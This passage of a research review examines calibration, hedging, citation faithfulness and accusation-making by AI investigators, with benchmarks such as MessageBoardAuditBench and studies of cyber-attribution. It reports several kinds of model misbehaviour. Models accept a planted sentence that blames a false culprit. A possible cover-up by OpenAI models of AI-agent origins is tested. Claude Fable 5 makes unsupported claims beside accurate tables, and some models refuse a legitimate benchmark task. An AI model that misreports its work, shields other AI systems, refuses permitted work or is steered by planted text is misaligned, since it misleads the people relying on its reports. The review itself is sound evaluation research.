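- between a model's internal uncertainty, which researchers often estimate from disagreement among repeated answers, and the certainty of its words
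- between a sentence and the source it cites

Say a model writes "Norvane almost certainly changed the entries" and cites the server log. Researchers could check how often such statements are true, whether the model would name Norvane again if it started over, and whether the log supports the sentence.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

The simplest experiments ask a model for an answer and a probability. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues did this in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or the exact wording of a famous book. Others were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. With four options, a model that guessed at random and honestly stated 25% would expect a Brier score of

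0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. The Brier score also rewards knowing the answer, so a model can do well on it without being especially good at estimating its own uncertainty.

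*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on a synthetic archive of financial records. The 41 questions were designed to need two to five linked look-ups. One version of the archive held only the relevant documents, and the other added many irrelevant ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Wijk and colleagues used to read the agents' transcripts, gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90% or more. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence and were right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. In the larger archive, the answers it gave with 90% or more confidence averaged 93.5% confidence and were right 89% of the time.

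Across the six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the larger archive had a stated confidence of at least 80%. But the marking program had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million". Under a provisional re-marking, the share fell to about 50%. The same fault makes models look less accurate than they are, so Sol's real gap may be smaller than 16 points.

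Web search makes calibration harder to assess. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested agents on questions whose answers are hard to find online. Answers given with 90–94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time. Stated confidence was still useful for ranking answers, since almost none given with less than 70% confidence were right.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared four models with and without search on 783 factual questions. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to 91% but worsened its Brier score from 0.15 to 0.29, and Kale concluded that search makes models overconfident. Overconfidence alone can't explain a score of 0.29, because a model that was right 91% of the time and always claimed certainty would score only 0.09. Either GPT-5 also gave many correct answers low confidence, or the scoring contained a mistake.

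### Internal uncertainty and words

Most reports express doubt in words. In 2024 Gal Yona and colleagues proposed a way to test whether a model's words match its own uncertainty. After the model answers a question, researchers collect more answers to the same question. If 15 of 20 agree that an employee sent the requests, the model's internal confidence in that claim is 0.75. A grader model rates how decisive the original wording sounds, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the difference between decisiveness and confidence. "An employee sent the requests" has a decisiveness of 1 and would score 0.75, while a version with "probably" might score close to 1.

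Researchers then average the scores so that each level of confidence counts equally. Otherwise a model whose confidence was nearly always high could score well by never hedging.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often stated answers firmly even when those answers changed from one attempt to the next. With the simple request for hedges that worked best on each set, the averages were between 0.50 and 0.62. In the researchers' own method, also called MetaFaith, a second model writes instructions telling the first to reflect on how sure it is and express this in its answer. The method improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred its answers to those from a simple request 83% of the time.

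Liu and colleagues tried three methods meant to bring models' confidence into line with their accuracy, and two of them made the wording much less faithful. On one set of questions, one of these two lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.13, and the other lowered it to 0.21. The third method mostly left faithfulness about the same or improved it.

A model can also get a high faithfulness score by hedging every answer equally. Researchers often treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence, because a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5 on average. But a model that described every answer as 50% likely to be right would get 0.75, because its wording would differ from its confidence by only 0.25 on average. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, so this model would beat them all. Researchers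 should therefore also check that the wording gets firmer as confidence rises. In the MetaFaith study, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence across sets of questions was weak for 14 of the 16 models, ranging from −0.22 to 0.23.

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, with frequent hesitations and corrections. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this hesitation reflects real doubt. They compared two small models with versions that had received extra training on examples of reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, even though one measure of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Prompts that had worked well in the MetaFaith study barely changed how faithfully reasoning models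 expressed their confidence.

Gani and colleagues also found that three ways of measuring internal confidence often disagreed about the same text, so a model may have no single level of confidence for its words to match. A hesitant phrase in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent was unsure, which matters for anyone who uses an agent's written reasoning as evidence of its intent, as Wijk and colleagues did.

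Agreement among repeated answers also isn't evidence of truth. A model given a false rumor about Norvane may name Norvane in 20 answers out of 20, and an unhedged accusation would then count as perfectly faithful.

### How models use and read probability words

A model might use hedges differently from people but still use them consistently, so readers could learn to translate them. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They calculated a model's average internal confidence when it used each hedge on one set, then used that average to predict its confidence on new questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets.

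The models ranked their hedges in a fairly consistent order, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If investigation reports have the same problem, "likely" may reflect one level of confidence in a paragraph about a server and another in a paragraph about motive.

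Models read isolated probability words much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. Models and people ranked the expressions in the same order. The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Some people take the word to mean almost no chance, and others nearly 50%.

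In a report, though, the word is attached to a claim. Petridis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Catarina Belem and colleagues, in which models assigned the same expression of uncertainty a higher probability when they judged the statement true than when they didn't. The effect was much larger than in people. A lead model that already suspects Norvane might therefore read "possibly Norvane" in another agent's note as a stronger claim than that agent's evidence supports.

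### Citations that don't support the sentence

Researchers audit citations by splitting a report into statements and comparing each with its sources. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, did this for AI search engines and for deep research agents, which read many web pages and write long reports. They built two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources supported it. Comparing the grids shows whether each cited source supports the statement that cites it.

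Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. For Perplexity's deep research agent, 97.5% of statements had no support in the sources it listed. This figure is questionable because the grader model that made about 80,000 of these judgments had a correlation of only 0.62 with human annotators on a sample of 100.

Other audits found fewer problems, partly because they counted different things. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Such benchmarks assume that the cited pages exist, but the paper estimates that 3–13% of cited URLs are fabricated.

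*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of the claims in AI-written financial reports could not be verified from their citations. One report stated that Britain's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the official page it cited gave the date as 3 November. Another gave the correct price of a takeover but cited a page that apparently never existed.

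*CompareDR* (2026) handles such cases by grading the citation and the fact separately. Its grader classes each citation as supported, partial, contradicted or lacking enough material to judge. The grader may not fill in missing premises or use other sources to make up for a bad citation. Under these rules, the claim "Norvane changed the entries", citing only the rental record, should count as partial at best, because the record connects Norvane only to the server. A more lenient grader might accept the claim because the record is genuine and concerns the right company.

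Even a strict check of this kind doesn't test whether the source is right, so an accurately cited rumor could pass. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that audits the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the source's reliability.

### Hedges and limits lost in summaries

A summary can also drop the limits on a finding, for example by turning "41 entries were too low on 3 March" into "Norvane's entries are too low". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26–73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all ten are now old.

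Later experiments looked at hedges. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports. A grader model compared how certain the two versions sounded. One X-ray report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for the findings, but a model's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote scientific findings as news, the level of certainty changed in 75% of cases. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models also changed the level of certainty, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% of its news rewrites and GPT-5.4 in 46%. The conventions of journalism don't seem to explain all of this, since the same grader found changes in only 24% of news versions written by people.

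These figures depend on fine judgments, and the people who rated a sample of the sentences agreed only weakly with one another, but the grader matched their average rating better than a typical rater did. Changes were much rarer when models reworded or summarized whole documents, affecting 15–25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2–5% of the sentences in medical reports. Nobody has yet checked the grader's judgments on whole documents against people's.

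Telling the models to preserve certainty, along with two other instructions, reduced the rate of changes in certainty in news rewriting from 64% to 42%, and increases became about as rare as decreases. That balance is fair on average, but it doesn't help someone accused in a sentence that became more certain.

Summaries of witness interviews may be especially prone to this problem. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which used Japanese YouTube videos, found that summarizing tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal hedges became relatively more prominent. If an employee says "I mean, I guess it was the manager?", the summary could state that the employee identified the manager.

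Anyone auditing summaries should count lost claims and lost hedges separately, because leaving a suspect out of an investigation summary is a very different mistake from naming one without the original hedge. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for medical summaries, separates the two by checking first whether the summary keeps a diagnosis and then whether it keeps the original level of doubt.

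### When agents read one another's notes

In a system with several agents, one model's summary becomes the next model's evidence. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having models paraphrase their own output five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain than the originals after one round, and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round.

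*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a shaky decision can look reliable once one agent passes it to the next as a clean result. In the paper's tests, passing on information about the first agent's uncertainty reduced overconfidence at the next step in every model.

Agents can become overconfident even when they preserve every hedge. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) explains that agents who share conclusions over time can count the same evidence more than once. If two agents each report Norvane's rental record and a lead model treats their notes as independent, the lead model applies the record's likelihood ratio of 8 twice. This raises the probability that Norvane made the changes from 0.67 to 0.94, above the 0.9 threshold for an accusation. Each note should therefore identify the records behind it as well as give a probability.

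Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this. In Sánchez's tests, models from the six companies tended to fail on the same questions, although the strength of this tendency depended heavily on how the answers were marked.

### Judgments of intent and blame

Evidence on how models infer intent from ambiguous conduct is much thinner, and much of it concerns moral judgment rather than investigation. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains the psychology of how people assign responsibility and blame. A person can cause harm without being fully responsible for it, for instance if they were coerced or couldn't have foreseen it. They can also be responsible without deserving blame, if they had a good justification. The paper's benchmark tests how models handle the considerations behind these judgments, including intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge and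 whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm. At Norvane, staff who knew about a faulty script and ignored it might deserve blame even though they never intended to falsify anything.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) examines how closely models agree with people when attributing responsibility in healthcare. But agreement with people is a doubtful standard for an investigator, because people's judgments of intent are biased. People are more willing to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful, a bias called the Knobe effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws on research into this effect to study models.

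*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024), a discussion paper, warns that a bad outcome could bias a model's conclusions about what people intended. It suggests holding models to a more objective standard than people, since most legal systems tie guilt closely to intent. A model with this bias might judge Norvane's edits more deliberate if they hid a dangerous leak than if they hid a trivial one, even with identical logs.

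There is better evidence that users can sway models in general. *Certainty robustness* (2026) challenged models' answers and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to flat contradiction, while Gemini 3 Pro was much more stable. The questions did not concern anyone's guilt. In WITNESS's test, Gemini changed its account of the Kyiv photograph to suit the user. That test was closer to an investigation, but it concerned a place rather than a culprit.

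Researchers could test accusations directly by giving a model the Norvane file several times and changing one detail each time. The client's opinion would be the easiest detail to interpret, because "We think they did it on purpose" adds no evidence and so shouldn't change the model's probability of intent. They could test framing by calling the changes "edits" in one version and "tampering" in another. The identity of the accused is harder to test, because replacing the cement maker with a hospital could reasonably change the prior probability of cheating. Swapping one invented company name for another would avoid this problem but miss any bias against cement makers.

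### Good scores on reports that overclaim

A report can score well on all of these measures and still accuse someone on weak evidence, partly because most reports contain far more simple facts than accusations. In a report with 100 statements, for example, a model might give 95 simple facts a confidence of 99% and five claims about motive a confidence of 90%. If 99% of such facts and half of such claims are true, average confidence over the whole report exceeds accuracy by only two points, which looks like good calibration, but the gap for the claims about motive is 40 points.

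Sánchez describes a single real case in which Claude Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, presented accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported claims about the study's design, with no obvious change in tone. One of the claims misdescribed what a program was for. A reader who had checked the tables would have had good reason to trust the claims too.

Citation audits can miss an accusation for a similar reason. A report might correctly cite the log, the rental record and the notice of the fine, then conclude without a citation that Norvane wanted to avoid paying. That sentence would barely affect the score in an audit that averages over all statements, and an audit that checks only cited statements would skip it.

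Separate scores for findings, attributions and intent claims would expose these problems, as with the analysis of the agents' transcripts. To score intent claims, researchers would also need cases where someone knows what the people involved intended. Writing the cases themselves is the surest way to get them.

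## Tests that give models a whole investigation

In September 2026, days after the report on DSE wiki appeared, another group of researchers introduced a test based on that investigation, MessageBoardAuditBench, in a post titled *How good are slop-vestigators?* In the test, a model receives the wiki's logs and writes a report, which is compared with the one the human investigators wrote.

### From the wiki's logs to a score

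The developers took the logs that the human investigators had published and removed the labels, which gave away key conclusions. The public logs hid 24 names, so the developers filled in realistic fictional ones. This recreated an impersonation that relied on a Cyrillic letter resembling a Latin "e". They also restored attack records that the human report quoted but the public logs left out. The models see only wiki pages and site records, whereas Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning.

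The model is prompted to work out "what happened and why" for an audience of AI safety researchers. It has ten minutes, thirty minutes or two hours to write 2,500 to 3,000 words, without web access or helper agents. The surrounding software shows it how many words and minutes remain, and tells it to continue if it tries to stop before using three-quarters of the time.

To make the answer key, the developers extracted 40 statements from the human report and dropped two that nobody could have discovered from the logs. The grader model, Claude Fable 5.1, scores how well each report covers each of the remaining 38, from 0 to 1. The developers rescale these scores so that 0.5 or less becomes 0 and only a score of 1 gets full credit. Coverage makes up 70% of the total score, and Fable's judgment of how well the opening summary conveys the main story makes up the other 30%.

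Claude Opus 5 led the twelve models with an average of 51.5%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (48.6%), Claude Opus 4.8 (45.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (45.4%). In all three of its two-hour runs, Opus 5 refused part of the task and the software switched to Opus 4.8, so its score partly reflects Opus 4.8's work. Fable 5.1 refused every request, so the developers left it out of the ranking. The post's summary gives the top models' coverage of the findings as up to 51%, but in the results section 51.5% is the combined score, which includes the mark for each model's summary.

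Models usually scored higher with more time. Sol scored 29% with ten minutes, 38.8% with thirty and 48.6% with two hours. GPT-6 Astra did worse with two hours than with thirty minutes, and its 38.4% was lower than the developers expected. When they asked the models from companies other than Anthropic for a 5,000-word version, Astra's coverage rose by six points, twice the next-largest increase, so it had apparently found more than it had first reported.

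### Marks for saying more

The published scoring method doesn't deduct points for false or unsupported claims, so an invented accusation in the body of a report takes up space but doesn't lower the score. A model that judges the evidence about the agents' origin too weak to support a conclusion gets the same zero as a model that never considered their origin.

The developers call all 38 statements "findings", but six of them, under the headings "Agent swarm origin" and "OpenAI response", concern who was responsible and how the company reacted. If all 38 count equally, each is worth 1.8 points of the combined score, and the six together are worth 11. Opus 5 and Sol are less than three points apart, so whether a model names an AI company could decide which of them ranks first.

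The rescaling can also lower the score of a hedged claim. If a report says, "Some agents identify themselves as OpenAI's, but we could not confirm this," and the grader considers that half a match, the 0.5 becomes 0. A report that says "These were OpenAI's agents" might get full marks, although the human investigators wrote only that the agents "appear to be". A fairer rubric would check both whether the model mentions the point and whether its confidence fits the evidence.

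The developers checked the grader's coverage scores on one report. Fable's scores were within 0.1 of theirs in 26 of 30 cases, but they had produced theirs by adjusting Fable's where they disagreed, which probably inflated the agreement. Their check on the summaries was stronger because they graded 36 of them before looking at Fable's marks. When they clearly preferred one summary to another, Fable's marks matched their preference 91% of the time. But both the developers and Fable were judging resemblance to the human report, so the check can't show whether either would detect an overclaim that the human report also made. The post also doesn't give separate figures for reports by Claude models, which would help show whether Fable's grading favors them.

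One reader of the post asked whether MessageBoardAuditBench tests investigation or only reconstruction. The model gets a fixed set of logs and has no one to ask, whereas Wijk and colleagues had to work out what their first transcripts were missing. The developers agreed that the benchmark leaves out such skills, and guessed that models aren't very good at requesting more information.

### Cover-up or caution?

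OpenAI's models often concluded that a group of AI agents had used the wiki, but rarely suggested that the agents came from inside an AI company. They scored much worse than other companies' models on the six statements about origin and response.

To test whether the models were protecting OpenAI, the developers made a second version of the logs, replacing "OpenAI" and "GPT" with "Anthropic" and "Claude", and the agents' Microsoft network addresses with Amazon ones. OpenAI's models had about the same average score on both versions. Sol's score on the six statements rose from 15% to 24% when the evidence pointed to Anthropic, but the developers found no statistically significant sign of loyalty to a particular company.

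A reader then asked whether OpenAI's models might be covering for other AIs. That would be a claim about a model's intent, and the developers put its probability at about 5%. They thought the models might instead have different standards for uncertain claims. The swap is some evidence against loyalty to OpenAI, since a loyal model should have named Anthropic more readily. It barely helps distinguish strict standards from a wish to protect AI agents in general, because either would keep a model silent in both versions. The developers found it odd that weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, raised the possibility of an internal origin when OpenAI's best models did not. This suggests the idea wasn't hard to think of, but it doesn't explain why a model left it out.

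Another reader wondered whether Astra had recognized its own writing style even though the names had been changed. The developers thought this was unlikely. They had considered having another model paraphrase every message, but decided it would be expensive and hard to do well.

Their other proposal, adding messages that make it obvious the agents came from inside a company, would be more informative. A model with strict standards of evidence should then name the company, while a model covering up might still avoid naming it. It would also help to know whether OpenAI's models are equally reluctant to make uncertain claims that have nothing to do with AI.

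Even if caution explains the low scores, a good report would have raised the possibility rather than leaving it out, because the agents' statements about themselves were in the logs. It would have given the evidence and said how sure the writer was.

### Naming the group behind a cyberattack

Other tests measure only whether a model can name the known group of hackers that carried out an attack. For *AthenaBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) collected 100 public reports on attacks and had GPT-5 rewrite each as a list of behaviors, with "they" in place of the group's name. People then removed leftover clues, such as a mention of "the Russian GRU hacking group". GPT-5 named the right group in 39% of cases, although it scored 92% on multiple-choice questions about cyber threats.

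This tests memory at least as much as investigation. One of the lists names three families of malware, and the expected answer is APT41, so a model that has memorized who used them can answer without weighing any evidence. The answer key also depends on the published reports being right. If forged evidence had misled a security company, as the header in Olympic Destroyer nearly did, a model that detected the forgery would be marked wrong. A model that declined to guess would also be marked wrong, because the marking allows only right or wrong.

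Scores on such tests depend heavily on the marking rules. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. CTI-Bench, an older benchmark with a similar task, has a strict marking rule and a lenient one, while AthenaBench has only a strict rule. Scores under these rules differed by a median of 33.5 percentage points across the ten models, and by 70 points for the most affected model. The two benchmarks also use different reports, which may explain part of the gap. The models ranked quite differently on the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of only 0.24.

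CTI-Bench's lenient rule accepts different names for the same hacking group, which makes sense because hacking groups have several names. APT28 and Fancy Bear, for example, are the same group. But the rule also gives credit for naming a related group. That may be reasonable in a test of general knowledge, but naming a related group in a published report would mean accusing the wrong party.

Berriche and colleagues also show how ignoring missing answers can inflate a test score. In another CTI-Bench task, on the causes of software vulnerabilities, the marking program left unreadable answers out of the score. Gemma 4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, got both right, and scored 100%. Its score over all 1,000 questions was 0.2%. A test that left out abstentions could likewise give 100% to a model that named a culprit only twice and was right both times, so developers need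 to report how often a model answers as well as how often it is right.

A model can also be right about the country behind an attack and wrong about the group. A single score for attribution would hide this difference, and it could encourage a model to name a group when the evidence only supports naming a country.

Two benchmarks come closer to the judgments an investigator has to make, but their marking is weak:

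- *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) asks whether a clue is a deliberate false flag and which evidence best supports a conclusion. It marks the explanations with BLEU, a measure of how many short sequences of words two texts share. "The log shows that Norvane changed the entries" and "The log never shows that Norvane changed the entries" share most of theirs.
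- *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) compares a model's description of an attacker with the original article. A description that faithfully repeats the article's mistaken accusation could get full marks for accuracy. It could also get full marks for "attribution", which here means citing the article.

### When researchers stage the attack

Researchers can avoid relying on somebody else's attribution by carrying out the attacks themselves. For *CFA-Bench*, De Santis, Huang and colleagues (2025) set up servers, attacked them 20 times and recorded the network traffic. An agent reads the recording and answers four questions: whether the attack worked, which service it targeted, whether that service was vulnerable, and which known flaw the attacker used. The paper mentions threat attribution among its tasks, but the agent is not asked to identify the attacker. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026)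 reports a best success rate of 23.5%, for an agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model.

CFA-Bench pairs each failed attack with a successful one that used the same flaw against the same service, a useful feature that other tests could copy. Five of its 20 attacks failed, four of them because the target ran a newer version of the software that was no longer vulnerable. An agent that always says the attack worked will be right in 75% of all cases, but it will get one case wrong in every pair.

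In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) also used a system they controlled. They built graphs connecting the events in its security logs, then had language models write 7,542 questions. Each question gives one point on a graph as background, and the answer is another point. The answers are therefore known, but because every question has one, the test can't show whether a model would abstain when the logs don't contain the answer.

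Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* that success on a task also doesn't show whether an agent used the evidence faithfully. An agent could name the right flaw because it is the most famous one for that service. Palmieri and colleagues found no open benchmark in common use for open-source investigation, and the studies they reviewed tested agents only when nobody was trying to mislead the agents.

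### One planted sentence

A model has to read an attribution correctly before it can weigh it. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 real reports on cyberattacks, averaging about 3,000 words. Some earlier studies with better results had used single sentences or short paragraphs. When the models extracted the name of the attacking group, 87–89% of their answers were right, but this fell to 72–77% when they also had to give the date the campaign began.

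Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration only for GPT-4o, the only one of the three models whose output probabilities were available. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 16 percentage points for the group's name and 25 for the campaign. Further training on examples widened the gap for campaigns to 48 points. When GPT-4o answered from memory about a group's goals, such as espionage, the gap was 13 points, and it fell to 4 when the prompt included examples. But a group's usual goals don't establish what it intended in a particular attack.

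The paper also calls the models inconsistent, but its evidence for this is weaker. When the researchers repeated each task ten times, the uncertainty ranges around the scores were at most 2 percentage points wide for extraction and 6 for questions from memory. Individual answers may have varied more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in an overall score.

*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the same collection. The gaps between stated confidence and accuracy were even larger, from 53 to 94 percentage points depending on the model and what it had to extract. Part of this comes from stricter marking. About 20% of the answers marked wrong were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key.

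Only about 1% of the models' answers marked wrong had no support in the text, while 66% were names that the report mentioned as background, such as a group known for a similar attack. Google's AI Overview may have made the same kind of mistake about Hunter Kozak, whose name appeared in stories about Charlie Kirk's death. A check for invented names would miss nearly all such errors.

Qian then added one sentence to each of 45 reports, in the report's own style, blaming a different organization. DeepSeek accepted the new culprit in 73% of cases and GLM in 96%, both with high confidence. A similar sentence about a false vulnerability misled DeepSeek in 96% of cases and GLM in all of them. The models' stated confidence was about the same for false answers as for true ones. Asking the same question several times did little to reveal the false answers, because the models repeated them about 89%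 of the time. When the added sentence explicitly said the vulnerability was unrelated to the case, DeepSeek still linked the two in 27% of reports and GLM in about 5%.

Both are cheap models, and Qian didn't run this experiment on GPT-6.1 Sol. A model told to extract a report's claims also has some reason to believe a sentence in that report. But the planted sentence contradicted the rest of the text, so a careful reader would have become less confident. An AI investigator that reads hundreds of web pages will sometimes come across such a sentence, and somebody may have put it there on purpose.

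### Pairs of cases that differ in one piece of evidence

None of these tests shows whether a model accuses someone only when the evidence is good enough. To find out, researchers need cases in which they know the truth and can change the evidence. They could write several versions of the Norvane file:

| Version | What a good report would say about responsibility |
|---|---|
| Original: the log and the rental record | Someone working for Norvane may have made the changes, but the records don't show who did |
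| Decisive evidence added: an employee's session and a manager's order to falsify the figures | Norvane made the changes, on a manager's order |
| Evidence of an intruder added: a stolen key and a log-in from an unfamiliar address | An intruder probably made the changes |
| Weak evidence planted: an anonymous post saying that Norvane's staff boasted about it | Almost the same as in the original |

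The model should list the 41 changed entries with the same confidence in every version of its report. Checking this would catch a model that becomes vague about everything when it is unsure who was responsible.

The researchers should give credit for a pair only if the model handles both versions correctly. A model that always accuses Norvane will then fail the pair that combines the original with the version containing decisive evidence, and so will a model that never accuses anyone. MessageBoardAuditBench's developers could create such a pair by removing the agents' statements about where they came from and the visits from OpenAI's addresses. A model that still named OpenAI with the same confidence would be relying on something other than the evidence in the logs.

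Deleting evidence can leave traces, though. If an index lists a file of access records that isn't there, a model might abstain because of the gap, or take it as a sign that someone hid the file. Replacing the file with one of similar length that doesn't settle the question would be safer. The researchers would also need many different cases. MessageBoardAuditBench runs each model several times, but always on the same incident, so its results are weak evidence of how a model would handle another one. The human report is also public, so future models may have read it in training.

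### What to award for a justified "we don't know"

Removing evidence from an invented case doesn't change who did it. If Norvane is guilty in the researchers' story, a program that grades reports by looking up the culprit will give credit for a lucky guess of Norvane, even when the case file no longer supports that conclusion. The researchers have to grade the report against what the evidence supports, which they can do by writing matched cases.

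Suppose they write ten files containing equivalent evidence, with only the names and dates changed. In six of the stories the company changed the entries, and in four an intruder did. Nothing in the files reveals which is which, so the right probability that the company did it is 60%. A model that names the company as if certain will be wrong in four cases out of ten, and each error has a Brier penalty of 1, for an average of 0.40. A model that says 60% every time has an average penalty of

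0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Marking for coverage gives a different ranking:

| What the report says | Average coverage mark (higher is better) | Average Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "The company did it." | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "There is a 60% chance that the company did it." | 0.60 at most | 0.24 |
| "The records do not show who did it." | 0 | 0.25, if abstaining counts as 50% |

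Under coverage marking, the bare accusation scores higher than abstaining and at least as high as the honest probability. If the grader deducts anything for the hedge, the bare accusation also scores higher than the honest probability.

The Brier score puts the bare accusation last, but it barely distinguishes the honest 60% from abstaining. It also ignores the extra harm of a false accusation. The researchers could therefore mark the decision to accuse separately, with 1 point for naming the right culprit, −9 for naming the wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the probability that the accusation is true, a model that makes it can expect

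p − 9(1 − p)

points. This is positive only when p is above 0.9, the threshold for an accusation in the earlier example. With a probability of 60%, naming the company loses 3 points on average, so the model should abstain. If decisive evidence raises the probability to 98%, naming the company gains 0.8 points on average, and a model that still abstains gives them up.

The penalty of 9 suits a published report, but a confidential note suggesting whom a regulator should question could have a smaller one. Researchers should also publish the rates of false accusations and needless abstentions, because two models can get the same total score while making very different mistakes. A report that abstains should get some credit for identifying the records that would settle the question, since an abstention is much more useful to a regulator who learns which records to request.

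### Checking the claims and the grader

A long report can contain hundreds of claims, which must be separated before marking. In *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that does this for foreign influence campaigns. It breaks each complex finding into single claims and turns each claim into a condition that a program can test. For instance, the claim that propaganda accounts post in sudden bursts passes if bursts distinguish known campaign accounts from ordinary ones. The agent also found more than 30 Russian bot accounts that an earlier investigation had missed.

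These checks work well for findings, but they can't establish who ran the accounts or why. In one of the two datasets, the social media platform supplied the label "Chinese state-backed", so no test on the posts could confirm it. Tseng and colleagues leave judgments of intent to human analysts.

Their datasets also show why a test needs many innocent parties. An agent that accused every account would be right 80% of the time on the Chinese dataset, where 617 of the 774 accounts belonged to the campaign, but only 2% of the time on the Russian one, where 584 of the 30,297 accounts were confirmed bots.

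Claims that a program can't test need a human or a grader model, and graders tend to disagree about the hardest ones. Qian had two language models judge whether each of 360 extracted names and techniques belonged to the attack. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.68 on all the items and 0.79 when Qian left out the borderline ones. In an investigation report, the borderline items are likely to include many of the accusations, so people should grade the accusations and leave the routine findings to the grader model. This is practical because most reports contain few accusations.

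Developers can test a grader the same way they test an investigator, with pairs of reports that differ in one phrase. One report might say that "a server that Norvane was renting" changed the entries, and the other might say that "Norvane" changed them. If a grader gives both the same mark, its scores can't show whether a model overclaims.

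## Training methods and what they achieved

Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a model loses nothing by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this teaches models to bluff, just as an exam without penalties for wrong answers teaches students never to leave a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average when a search doesn't settle the question.

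### Stating the penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, as part of each question, how confident it must be before answering. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper lists it as 2, a slip that a later version corrects.) A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

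p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points for answering, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. With the attribution to Norvane at 0.64, naming the company would lose 0.44 points on average, so the model should abstain. With t at 0.5 the penalty is 1, and naming Norvane would gain 0.28 points. The penalty of 9 for a false accusation, suggested earlier for published reports, is the same rule with t at 0.9.

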